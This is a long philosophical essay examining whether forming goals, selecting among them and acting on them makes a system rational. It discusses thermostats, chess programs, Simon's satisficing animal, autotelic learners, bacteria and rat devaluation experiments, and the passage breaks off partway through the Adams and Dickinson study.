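# Can Forming and Selecting Goals Alone Make an Agent Rational?

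## The question and what its terms mean

Rationality, in the ordinary sense, means believing and acting for good reasons. Philosophers have often treated it as what sets human beings apart from other animals. Economists, biologists and computer scientists also apply the word to firms, foraging animals and programs, and they may not all mean the same property. They disagree about the minimum a system must do to count as rational. One of the least demanding answers is that a system is rational if it forms goals, selects among them and acts on the selection. On this view, it needs neither consciousness nor free will, and it doesn't matter whether it evolved or was programmed.

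A rat learns to press a lever for food. The food then makes it ill, and it doesn't press the lever the next time it is there (psychologists call this a devaluation experiment). A chess program gives up its queen, the most powerful piece, because it has computed that the sacrifice forces checkmate. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. Which of these three are rational, and what would settle the question?

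Much of the answer depends on which notion of rationality is used. In *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*, Kacelnik (2004) distinguished three, one for each discipline in his title. Melis, in *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?*, describes biological rationality as behaviour that is adaptive or helps survival, such as the eye-blink, and economic rationality as behaviour that maximises utility. The rat does well by the biological standard because avoiding food that sickened it helps it survive, whereas neither machine has a life to preserve. The chess program does well by the economic standard if winning counts as utility.

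The philosophical standard is hard to meet. Savanah (2015), asking whether rats can reason, took rationality to be a process of conscious inference, which a rat does not demonstrate merely by not pressing a lever. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, an encyclopedia entry on animal cognition, instead defined being rational as reasoning by logic. This definition does not require a particular physical mechanism, so both computers and organisms can qualify.

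### The sufficiency claim

The claim about goals approaches the three cases differently. It looks at how a system comes to pursue one thing rather than another. Stated exactly, the sufficiency claim is that a system is rational if it meets these conditions:

1. It forms goals: some process in the system gives it goals that it did not have before.
2. It selects among them: some process in the system settles which of the available goals directs its behaviour now.
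3. It acts on the goal selected.

The claim is that meeting all three conditions is enough to make a system rational. It leaves open whether something could be rational without meeting them, as perhaps a pure theorist with beliefs and no goals could be.

The thermostat is a useful test of how strict the conditions are. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals even to a machine this simple. His thermostat has exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy considered such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs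 it to understand a thermostat, and that he was pressing the point partly to provoke. He also denied that complexity was the issue, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is harder to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to it.

McCarthy wanted the ascribed beliefs and goals to make a machine's behaviour "somewhat rational", by which he meant that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. The thermostat does that, but it doesn't form and select goals, as the sufficiency claim requires. It has only one goal, so it has nothing to select, and a person chooses any new target temperature set on the dial. The rat and the chess program are better candidates, though whether the program qualifies depends largely on whether a goal that serves another goal counts as newly formed.

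The computer scientist Allen Newell, writing in *AI Magazine* in 1981, came closer to the claim. He proposed that some systems can be described purely by what they know, what they want and what they can do. He defined a goal as knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent strives to realise. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs behaviour in these systems. It states that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. The law takes the goals as given and does not cover cases in which several goals apply at once, for which Newell had to add further principles. He also cautioned in a footnote that he did not mean the law as an answer to the philosophical debate about rationality. The sufficiency claim therefore combines ideas, some from McCarthy and some from Newell, and neither should be credited with all of it.

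### Two readings

The sufficiency claim is ambiguous because "rational" can contrast with either "arational" or "irrational", and most of what follows depends on the difference. Something is arational if standards of rationality do not apply to it at all, as they do not apply to digestion or the weather. It is irrational if the standards apply and it fails to meet them. On the weaker reading of the claim, a system that forms and selects goals can be assessed as rational or irrational, so it is no longer arational. On the stronger reading, a system that forms and selects goals and acts on them behaves rationally, so its conduct is not irrational either.

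The weaker reading is the older one. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome traces the English adjective "rational" to 1398 and finds that for about two hundred years it had one meaning, "having the faculty of reason". People applied it only to things that could have this faculty: persons, creatures, souls and minds. That meaning survives when someone calls human beings rational animals, which doesn't imply that any particular person is acting rationally.

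Why is the other reading so much stronger? Rational conduct implies openness to assessment, but the converse fails, because everything irrational is open to assessment too. An experiment shows how wide the gap is. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, described it in the 1970s (Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, was summarising other people's results). Subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and earn a reward for each correct prediction of the next. The best policy is always to predict the commoner symbol, which is right 70% of the time. Subjects almost never do this. They look for a pattern, and end up guessing each symbol about as often as it occurs, so their rate of success is

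0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The only exceptions known to Simon were expert game theorists at the Rand Corporation.

These subjects meet all three conditions, since they have taken on a goal, put it ahead of whatever else they might be doing, and are acting on it. They still do worse than they could by the standard of that goal. A defender of the stronger reading can reply that "acts on the goal" ought to mean "takes good means to the goal". I think this is the natural repair, but it makes the conduct rational by adding a demand for good means, so forming and selecting goals is no longer what makes it rational.

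The weaker reading is still a substantive claim. It implies that a rat or a chess program could be irrational rather than merely malfunctioning, which many philosophers would dispute.

### Goals, functions and rewards

A goal is a state that a system acts to bring about, adjusting its behaviour when conditions change. For example, a rat that presses a lever for food will try another path to the lever if its usual one is blocked. Getting the food is its goal.

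A function is what a trait or part is for. On many accounts, it has that function because past selection favoured the effect. DiDomenico (2014), in *Teleofunctionalism and the Normativity of Practical Rationality*, gives the examples of hearts, which are for pumping blood, and the mechanism that turns a sunflower, which is for pointing it at the sun. A defective mechanism that never turns the flower still has this function but fails to perform it. A goal, unlike a function, has to show up in how the system behaves. The function of a rat's hunger may be to keep the animal fed and breeding, but the rat's goal is to get the food pellet.

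A reward is the number that a learning program is trained to increase. Suppose a program learns chess by playing against itself, and the training procedure adds a point, its reward, for each win. After training, the program no longer receives points but still tries to reach checkmate, which is now its goal. A program's goal can also differ from what was rewarded. If captures and wins nearly always went together during training, the finished program might have captures as its goal and pass up a quick checkmate to take a rook.

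A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves another goal. When the chess program gives up its queen to draw the opposing king into the open, exposing the king is a subgoal and checkmate is the final goal. If the king turned out to be safe in the open, the program would no longer have a reason to expose it.

### Instrumental, structural and responsive to reasons

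"Rational" also needs a narrower definition. The notion closest to the sufficiency claim is instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing towards quitting.

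Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), a person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but does not intend to get on it. One can see that something has gone wrong without knowing anything about the shops or judging whether the groceries are worth the trip.

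Being responsive to reasons means responding to what actually counts for or against an attitude or an action. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes even though there are strong reasons against the bet. An honest mistake can also leave someone with a coherent intention but no reason to act on it. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a person who wants a gin and tonic and is holding a bottle of petrol that she takes for gin. She can coherently intend to mix it with tonic, but on a theory that ties reasons to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do so. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) concludes that structural rationality is not the same as responsiveness to any kind of reasons. Some philosophers, including Broome, go further and use the word "rationality" only for coherence.

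The three conditions don't guarantee coherence. A system could meet them and still select one goal, then an incompatible one a minute later, and keep undoing its own work. The conditions also include nothing about reasons. The stronger reading is therefore plausible only if it refers to instrumental rationality.

### Simon's contrast

One can still ask whether instrumental success depends on what a system does or on how it decides what to do. Simon thought economists and psychologists had been talking past each other on this point. He called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given constraints. His example was finding the cheapest adequate diet, with fixed prices and fixed limits on nutrients and calories. Once the goal and the limits are set, a standard calculation gives the answer. The psychology of the person choosing the food doesn't matter, so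 choosing the right diet by a lucky guess would be just as rational in this sense.

Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon later described procedural rationality as the effectiveness of the procedures for choosing, "in light of human cognitive powers and limitations" (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*). The limitations matter because people often can't work out the best answer. A travelling salesman could find the shortest round trip through twenty cities by listing every route, but there are about 60 million billion of them. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be about good methods of search. Chess experts also examine only some of the possibilities. Studies that Simon reported found that they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move and stop when they reach one that is good enough.

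The thermostat meets the substantive standard, since it does what suits its goal, but it does not deliberate. The sufficiency claim belongs on the procedural side, because formation and selection are processes inside the system. But it is a weaker requirement than Simon's, which was *appropriate* deliberation. A program that formed its goals at random and drew lots among them would also meet the first two conditions. Whether one would call that program rational in any sense is a fair test of how far one accepts the claim.

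In ethics, "substantive" rationality usually differs from Simon's sense of the term because it includes judging an agent's goals, which Simon takes as given. Philosophers who contrast "substantive" with "structural" rationality mean responsiveness to reasons, and Tenenbaum (2021), in *Rational Powers in Action I*, uses "substantive practical rationality" for the principles that guide an agent in choosing a conception of the good life. It is safest to reserve "substantive" for Simon's sense and call the ethical sense "responsiveness to reasons".

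### Four proposed additions

Someone who finds the three conditions too weak can try to strengthen them in four main ways. The first is to require that the goals be the system's own, and not simply put there by a designer or natural selection. The second is to require that the system be able to fail by the standard of its own goals. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* also requires the possibility of mistake, though it allows that animals can have reasons for action. The third, from the philosopher John Searle, is to require free will, which he connects with "the gap", his name for the experience that one's reasons do not causally suffice for one's decision or action. The fourth is to require reasons for the goals themselves. This draws on what Parfit's *Rationality and reasons* (2001) calls value-based theories, in which reasons come from what is worth achieving and not from what the agent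 happens to want.

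## How a system forms goals and chooses among them

The three conditions of the sufficiency claim name processes without describing them. A full description includes at least five stages: candidate goals arise, and the system evaluates them, selects one, commits to it, and eventually reaches or drops it. Psychologists divide human action similarly. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer proposed in 1987 that a person deliberates over possible goals, prepares to carry out the chosen one, acts, and then evaluates the result. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, found surprisingly little evidence that the conscious experience of these phases triggers the processes behind them. If conscious experience doesn't trigger them, a system could perhaps go through the same stages without any experience, as the sufficiency claim allows.

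### Where candidate goals come from

Many new goals come from old ones. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street by walking the length of a block, crossing an intersection, and repeating until the 1400 block. "Walk the length of a block" is itself a program, which consists of stepping with the left foot, stepping with the right, and checking whether the block has ended. The system works down through the levels until it reaches a step it can execute directly, and it keeps its place at every level. Reaching the end of this block is a subgoal, which the system has only because a higher routine called for it.

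Here a programmer wrote the subgoals in advance, but a system that plans can find its own. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) review research on people, animals and learning programs. They note that an agent that plans can adopt a subgoal it has never reached before, because it predicts that the subgoal will help satisfy a need.

Goals also come from learning that an outcome is valuable, but an agent first has to learn that it can bring the outcome about. According to the ideomotor theories that Hommel draws on, people associate each movement with the effects they perceive, and can later produce the movement by thinking of the effect. A baby whose kick accidentally shakes a rattle could later kick to hear the rattle. Reaction times provide some evidence for this, since people start an action faster when its expected effects are compatible with it, for example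 when the action and its effect are on the same side.

A goal can gain value through repeated success. An agent that keeps passing through a door on its way to food eventually stores a value for reaching the door. It can then aim for the door without working out again what lies beyond it. Rats learn the value of foods in a related way, which psychologists call incentive learning. People also pick up goals from one another. A child may decide to become a doctor because a parent is one, without calculating whether the career is worth the training.

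A more unusual way to form goals is to invent them for the sake of learning. Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and earns reward for getting better at reaching them. Suppose a robot arm has practised three goals, and we compare its latest twenty attempts at each with the twenty before. It touched the nearest block 19 times in both batches. It stacked two blocks 6 times in the earlier batch and 9 in the later one. It never lifted a block that was glued to the table. The arm's learning progress is the change in its success rate, which is 0 for touching, 0.15 for stacking and 0 for lifting. It therefore practises stacking until it succeeds nearly every time, at which point its progress there also falls to zero and it needs another goal.

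Learning progress can only rank goals that already exist, so the agent also needs a generator to produce new ones. The generator might recombine old goals (three blocks instead of two) or pick states the agent has rarely reached. It can only draw on outcomes the agent can represent. For example, a robot arm whose program can't represent colour will never set itself the goal of sorting the blocks by colour.

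People seem to do something similar. In the studies that Molinaro and Collins review, people moved on to harder goals as they improved at easier ones, and favoured tasks where they could learn the most. Children also invent goals with no obvious use. When experimenters asked them to fetch items from a room, the children did so efficiently, but when asked to do it playfully, they added steps such as following patterns on the floor. Molinaro and Collins admit that nobody knows much about how such goals help people acquire useful skills, and they think there is still no comprehensive model of how people create goals.

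### Simon's organism

A system with several goals needs a way to choose between them. An economist might give every outcome a utility, a number on a single scale, and have the system choose the action with the highest expected utility. Simon wanted to know how much simpler the mechanism could be. In his 1956 paper "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", he described an imaginary animal that survives without assigning utilities to outcomes or maximizing expected utility.

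Franks (1994) sets out the assumptions of the basic model in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*. The animal's only need is food, and it lives on a network of paths. A fraction *p* of the junctions, scattered at random, hold enough food for one meal. Each junction has *d* paths leading onwards. The animal can see *v* moves ahead and can make at most *H* moves between meals without starving. It explores at random until it sees food, goes to it and eats. If a meal supplies more energy than the animal spends finding the next one, it can rest for the remaining time.

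Each move brings *d*^*v* new junctions into view. The animal must see food within *H* − *v* moves, since it may need *v* more to get there. Its probability of starving before the next meal is therefore

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v).

Simon took *p* to be 1/10,000, *d* to be 10, *v* to be 3 and *H* − *v* to be 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new junctions, with a probability of about 0.095 that at least one has food. Over 100 moves, the probability of seeing no food is about 0.00005. If the animal has 133 moves, the risk falls below one in 100,000. If it has 100 moves but can see four moves ahead instead of three, the risk is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A blind animal that found food only by stumbling on it would have about a 1% chance of finding any in 100 moves.

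The same approach works for several needs. In 1967 Simon referred back to the earlier model when he described how an animal could handle both hunger and thirst. Each drive grows with the time since the animal last ate or drank, and generally grows faster if the body can store less of what satisfies it. When a drive passes its threshold, it becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the animal is doing. Less urgent goals wait in a queue until the animal finishes the current one.

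Simon said that queuing works if the animal's goals take up, on average, a small fraction of its time, and if each goal arises well before the animal must meet it to survive. An animal could easily meet the first requirement. Food comes into view after about 10 moves on average and takes about three more to reach, so a meal uses 13 or 14 of the animal's 103 moves. The animal would have plenty of time to look for water, even if water were just as scarce.

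This animal has no overall utility function. Each need has its own threshold, so the animal never has to work out how much water a meal is worth. Simon called this behaviour "satisficing", meaning that it meets each need to a specified level without finding the best path. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) had already applied the idea to people whose values have no common denominator. Someone who cares about a job's salary, climate, prestige and pleasantness could set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all four. The minimums rise if acceptable jobs turn out to be easy to find and fall if they are hard to find.

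Some evidence suggests that real animals put minimum needs first. Kagel, Dwyer and Battalio (1985), in *Bliss points vs. minimum needs*, compared two models of choice using data from experiments on food and fluid consumption. In one model, an animal tries to get as close as possible to an ideal combination, its "bliss point". In the other, it meets its minimum requirements for survival and then divides its remaining effort however it likes. The minimum-needs model fitted the data better. This only partly supports Simon, since both models assume that the animal has preferences between combinations.

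The biologists Stephens and Krebs objected in 1986 to the idea that animals satisfice, arguing, in Franks's summary, that competition over evolutionary time should replace the merely sufficient with the efficient. Simon's animal has no competitors. If rivals ate nine-tenths of the food, *p* would fall to 1/100,000 and the risk of starving before the next meal would rise to about 37%. An animal facing that risk would be under strong pressure to search better. Franks accepts the point about competition but thinks Simon was still right that the environment sets many of the limits on rational choice. Simon's model is relevant to the sufficiency claim because it shows that selecting among goals doesn't require a single scale of value.

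### Choosing one goal and keeping to it

Many systems compare goals on a common scale. Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as the same general kind of decision as choosing an action, but one level up. At the upper level, the agent weighs each goal's benefits against its drawbacks and picks one. At the lower level, it picks actions that lead to that goal. The chosen goal also changes what counts as success at the lower level. For example, two skiers on the same slope, one racing and one looking for friends, notice different things, consider different turns and find different outcomes rewarding.

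A small example shows how selection might work. An animal can see both a bush with berries and a pond. Its hunger is 0.6 and its thirst 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1. The berries are partly hidden, so the cue for food has a strength of 0.5, while the pond is in plain view and the cue for water has a strength of 0.9. The animal's priority for each goal is the need multiplied by the strength of the cue:

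food: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

water: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The animal goes to the pond and drinks, although it is hungrier than it is thirsty. By the time its thirst has fallen to 0.1, water scores only 0.09 and food has the higher priority. (The rule is too simple as it stands. Food that the animal can't see or smell scores zero however hungry it is, so it would never go looking for any.)

With this rule, however, the animal stops drinking before its thirst falls to 0.1. It leaves as soon as water scores less than 0.30, which happens at a thirst of about 0.33. Suppose the bush is ten minutes away, thirst rises by 0.01 for every minute away from the pond, and the other numbers stay the same. A minute after the animal leaves, its thirst is 0.34, water scores 0.306, and it turns back. It takes a few sips, sets off again, and turns back again, so it never reaches the berries.

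The remedy is to reward persistence by adding a bonus of 0.10 to the score of whichever goal the animal is already pursuing. The animal now stays at the pond until its thirst falls to about 0.22, when water's score with the bonus drops to food's 0.30. Once it leaves, food gets the bonus and scores 0.40. The animal will turn back only if its thirst rises above 0.44, which would take about 22 minutes, and it reaches the bush in ten. But the bonus can be too large. At 0.45, the animal would stay at the pond after its thirst had gone completely, until its hunger passed 0.9.

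This is a problem for the stronger reading of the sufficiency claim. Without the bonus, the animal has goals, selects between them by a sensible rule and acts on its selection at every moment, yet it goes hungry within sight of food. Its conduct over the hour is hardly rational, even though no single choice looks wrong. A defender could reply that real selection includes commitment, but this adds to the three conditions.

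People commit to goals too, sometimes more than they should. In an experiment that Molinaro and Collins describe, participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had planned a route, a seemingly random disruption put them closer to the target they hadn't chosen. They typically kept to the original plan, although switching would have been faster. One possible reason is that switching requires people to reorganise their attention around the new goal. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, also argue that old goals leave traces in memory that interfere with the current one.

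Simon listed four ways a routine can stop pursuing its subgoal. It may achieve the subgoal, as when a chess program finds a checkmate. It may achieve it well enough, as when a program looking for a move that wins at least a pawn finds one. It may run out of time and take the best option so far, which Simon called impatience. Or it may try all its methods and fail, which he called discouragement. An emergency can also interrupt a goal before any of these happens. Simon's examples of causes included sudden noises, bodily needs and anxious memories, and he linked such interruptions with emotion. Afterwards the system may resume the goal or abandon it.

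### When no single goal wins

Simon doubted that people's goals are as separate as in the account so far, in which a system pursues one goal and postpones the others. A hungry gentleman of his time would dress for dinner and eat cooked beef, legally obtained, with a knife and fork. We could equally well describe his goal as dining in his dinner jacket or as satisfying his hunger. He was looking for an action that met a whole set of criteria.

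Hommel makes this the basis of his theory. In his account, a person stores actions together with their effects in what he calls event files. Criteria come from biological drives, from acquired needs such as achievement or affiliation, and from instructions, which may be arbitrary. Each criterion activates the event files that match it, and the files compete until the best match wins. Suppose someone at a party is thirsty, wants company and has promised to drive home. Drinking beer with friends matches two of the criteria, and so does drinking water alone in the kitchen. Drinking lemonade with friends matches all three, so the person does that. If there is no lemonade, the outcome depends on how strong each criterion is at the time.

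It is hard to say which goal this person has selected, because the process selects an action and several goals influence the result. The second condition of the sufficiency claim requires some process that settles which goal directs behaviour now. To cover this case, it would have to allow a process that settles how much each goal counts. That change seems reasonable, but it creates a problem for the stronger reading, because Hommel expressly denies that such a competition guarantees a coherent or rational outcome. The criteria have different origins, work over different timescales and vary in strength.

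The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles, made of a few connected parts, that move in response to things like light. People watching them would probably describe them as having goals and preferences. Hommel concludes from this that a goal may exist only in the observer's head, and that whether anything in the agent corresponds to it is an empirical question. He thinks the evidence on ideomotor learning suggests that something in people does correspond to their goals.

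### The regress of criteria

All these mechanisms use a criterion to choose between goals, such as need times cue strength, learning progress or a minimum salary. One can then ask how the system came to have that criterion, and the question leads to a regress:

1. To select one goal over another, a system needs a criterion.
2. Either the system selected this criterion or it did not.
3. If it did, it needed a further criterion, and step 2 applies to that one as well.
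4. No finite system has an endless series of criteria.
5. So every selection ultimately depends either on a criterion that the system did not select or on an arbitrary choice.

Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that their theory is circular, because goals affect what an agent finds rewarding, and rewards affect which goals it values and selects next. Someone who takes up chess may start to enjoy winning, and then choose to play more. No criterion in this loop is fixed, but the loop starts with whatever the person valued before the first game. It can change that original criterion, but it doesn't explain where the criterion came from.

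Simon's job-seeker faces the same difficulty. The minimum salary rises and falls with the offers available, but the rule for adjusting it is fixed. In a 1953 footnote, Simon left the problem of finding a rational process for setting such levels to a later paper.

Arbitrary choice is not very troubling, at least when the options are equally good. In an old story usually attributed to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey starves because it stands exactly midway between two identical piles of hay. Choosing a pile at random would have saved it. But if one pile were rotten, a random choice would ignore a difference that matters to the donkey's own goal. So a system that chose all its goals arbitrarily would hardly be selecting among them.

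### Final goals and given criteria

The regress suggests that systems may only ever select subgoals. Whether this is so depends on what selecting a final goal means. In one sense, the animal at the pond does select between final goals, because it doesn't drink in order to eat or eat in order to drink. Eating and drinking both keep it alive, but staying alive may be only the function of its hunger and thirst, not a goal it has. People seem to be similar. Beaudoin and Sloman argued in *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (1991) that humans have several independent motivators, and that no single top-level goal explains all the others.

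The priority rule determines which of its final goals the animal acts on now, but not which final goals it has. The animal may not even form a goal when it gets hungry, since one could equally say that a goal it has always had becomes active again.

The robot arm is a harder case. It stops stacking blocks when it stops improving, which suggests that stacking is a subgoal and learning is the final goal. But learning progress is the arm's reward, and a reward need not be a goal. The part of the program that moves the blocks may contain nothing about progress and just adjust the arm until the blocks are stacked. On this description, stacking is a final goal for as long as the arm pursues it, and the system did select it, although by a criterion that a designer supplied.

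A subgoal can also turn into a final goal. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may keep running after losing the weight because they enjoy it. Running is then a new final goal, though the runner may never have chosen to have it. Molinaro and Collins describe how reward can increase the stored value of a goal and make an agent more likely to select it again. They use the same mechanism to explain compulsive drug-seeking. So some systems do form new final goals, but the process can be closer to conditioning than to choice, and it can do them serious harm.

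A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that an agent can be rational even if its criterion for choosing goals is given. Every chooser, including a person, has to start with some given criterion, so if that ruled out rationality, nobody would be rational. Simon's models also take an agent's preferences as given, and instrumental rationality is only about means.

This reply works better for some parts of the criterion than for others. Suppose the pond in the earlier example is salty, but salt water gives the animal just as strong a cue as fresh water. The animal drinks, gets thirstier and drinks again. It is following its criterion perfectly, but the criterion is bad by the standard of the animal's own goal of relieving its thirst. A system that can learn would reduce the strength it gives to that cue. So this part of the criterion can be criticized even if it is given at the start.

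Another animal might give thirst twice the weight its neighbours do, and so drink more often and eat less. This serves its goal of drinking better and its goal of eating worse, and neither goal provides a standard for judging whether the trade is a mistake. If the animal also had survival as a goal, that might provide one. Otherwise, instrumental rationality gives no grounds for criticising its weights. Calling them a mistake would then require a standard for judging final ends themselves, which some philosophers believe exists. A defender of the sufficiency claim can do without such a standard, but must then accept that the animal is no less rational than its neighbours.

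## Goals in evolved organisms

Natural selection, not the animal, sets the starting weight of an animal's thirst against its hunger. It does this by favouring animals whose weights kept them alive and breeding. This doesn't show that selection also gives organisms their goals, because selection gives a trait a function, and a function isn't yet a goal.

### What a heart lacks

Suppose that in an ancient population a few animals had a slightly stronger muscular tube that moved blood. Their tissues got more oxygen, they left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the stronger tube. After many generations almost every animal had one. The tube is there because it moved blood, so moving blood is its function. It also made a noise just as reliably, but the noise never helped any ancestor breed, so making a noise is not its function.

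*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) bases its account of goals on this theory, known as the selected-effects theory of function. Butlin points out that performing its function well doesn't make the heart an agent. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart keeps squeezing and doesn't look for another route for the blood, whereas a thirsty animal whose path to the pond is blocked looks for another path.

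Functions also belong to more kinds of thing than goals do. Okasha (2022) notes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers don't do anything by themselves. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day and so stay in roughly constant light. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton respond to light, but selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit associated with light, such as avoiding predators. In a tank with a lamp and no fish, the plankton could reach their goal of constant light without benefiting from it.

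### Where biologists find goals

Okasha examined three settings in which biologists attribute goals, and asked whether the attributions are literally true. One is a mid-twentieth-century debate about what makes any living process goal-directed. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved genetic program guides such a process to an endpoint. His examples included a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched and a bacterium swimming towards oxygen. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked at behaviour instead, and thought that a goal-directed process can reach its endpoint by several routes and compensates for disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%.

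Okasha is not satisfied with either answer. Genes respond too much to their surroundings to work like a stored program. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether there is a goal or what it is. A marble can also reach the bottom of a bowl from many starting points, and a salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up, so its goal can't be wherever its journey ends. Okasha suspects that developing embryos, migrating birds and engines may have little in common except that people readily see purposes in them. If something does unite them, the most promising candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint and helps to cause the process.

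In the second setting, the study of animal minds, researchers use a stricter notion and call behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from something like a belief and a desire. Okasha tentatively accepts that some animals behave this way, since human behaviour comes from inner representations and other animals have related brains. But behaviour that looks planned can have a simple cause. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and on the account Okasha cites, they do this by following a rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

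Evolutionary biologists also treat organisms as if they were agents. They may say that a rat kills malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. They don't mean this literally, since the rat's "goal" is the function of her behaviour. But Okasha thinks this way of speaking is useful only when an organism's traits all contribute to its reproductive success. For example, a parasitic liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening, and a sheep may then eat the ant. A biologist would be confused if she looked for one purpose behind the ant's foraging, which helps the ant, and its climbing, which helps the fluke.

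These as-if goals can't support the sufficiency claim, which requires goals that help explain what an organism is doing now. If as-if goals counted, every well-adapted organism, even a daisy, would have the goal of leaving descendants, though no process in the daisy would have formed that goal. It would also be unclear whether the goal belonged to the organism or to its genes.

### The right kind of history

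Some philosophers think that whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. Fred Dretske held that an agent must have learned its behaviour. For example, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and learns to eat them in particular. The bird's visual state now causes pecking because that state indicates that a red pellet is there.

Butlin thinks this is not enough, and that the learning must also be sensitive to what an action makes possible next. For example, a rat at a junction in a maze might get no food by turning left, but reach a passage where pressing a panel brings food. If the rat learns to turn left because of where that leads, the turn has instrumental value, and Butlin would count the rat as an agent with a goal. Selection shaped hearts over many generations, but no heart learned that one beat would put it in a better position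 for the next.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why learning should be required, when evolution can also fit behaviour to circumstances. One answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying, and he grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it. The sufficiency claim has a better reason to require something like learning, because its first condition is that a process in the system gives it goals it did not have before. Evolution can produce that process, but an organism whose genes fixed all its goals would fail the condition.

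Butlin accepts that a perfect copy of an adult human that came together by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning. People who find this hard to believe may prefer the view of Barandiaran and Rama in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They ground functions and goals in how an organism currently maintains itself. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its pumping, and the heart depends on the rest of the body. They say goal-directed behaviour requires the organism to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action when something disturbs it, and end it appropriately, by registering success, persisting or giving up. The swamp copy could do all this immediately, without a history of learning.

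### Bacteria and a trumpet-shaped cell

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, then swims off in a new, largely random direction. Proteins on its surface detect substances such as sugars, and chemical changes to those proteins keep a record of the last few seconds. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer, and it can approach the food without having to steer or represent where the food is. If it swims 20 micrometres a second, and runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds while runs down it last 1 second, one run of each kind takes it 30 micrometres towards the food and 20 away, a net gain of 10.

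This process, called chemotaxis, fits much of Nagel's account. The bacterium can reach the sugar from anywhere nearby, and it makes its way back if a current sweeps it away. When it meets an attractive and a repellent substance together, its response depends on which has the stronger effect, but this is more like adding two numbers than selecting between goals. Its record of the last few seconds changes only how often it tumbles, not how strongly sugar attracts it. The bacterium acts in a way that suits its needs without forming a goal.

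*Stentor roeselii* is also a single cell, though large enough to see without a microscope. It is shaped like a trumpet, attaches by its narrow end and feeds by drawing water into the wide one. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings directed a stream of irritating particles at it. The cell first bent away. If the particles kept coming, it reversed its cilia, the tiny hairs that drive the water, and pushed the particles away. Then it contracted into its tube, and finally let go and swam away. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the experiment with plastic beads in 2019. They found that individual cells varied a lot, but that the responses did form a hierarchy in which cells generally bent and reversed their cilia before contracting, and contracted before detaching. Once a cell had begun contracting, it either contracted again or detached, with probabilities consistent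 with a fair coin toss.

*Stentor* comes closer to the sufficiency claim than the bacterium does. It responds differently to the same particles depending on what it has already done, and the less demanding responses come first. Contracting also stops the cell from feeding, so in a sense avoidance takes over from feeding. But all four responses serve one goal, which the cell has from the start. The cell selects only among means to that goal, and it may have no criterion for its last selection.

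### The rat and the lever

Rats provide the best-known evidence of goals in an animal without language. Okasha describes two tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for whether an action is goal-directed. The action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and on the causal connection between the action and the outcome. The 1981 experiments used a version of the first test on rats.

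In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food from the lever, and the control group an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to make a rat ill after it has eaten by injecting it with lithium chloride (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Afterwards, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

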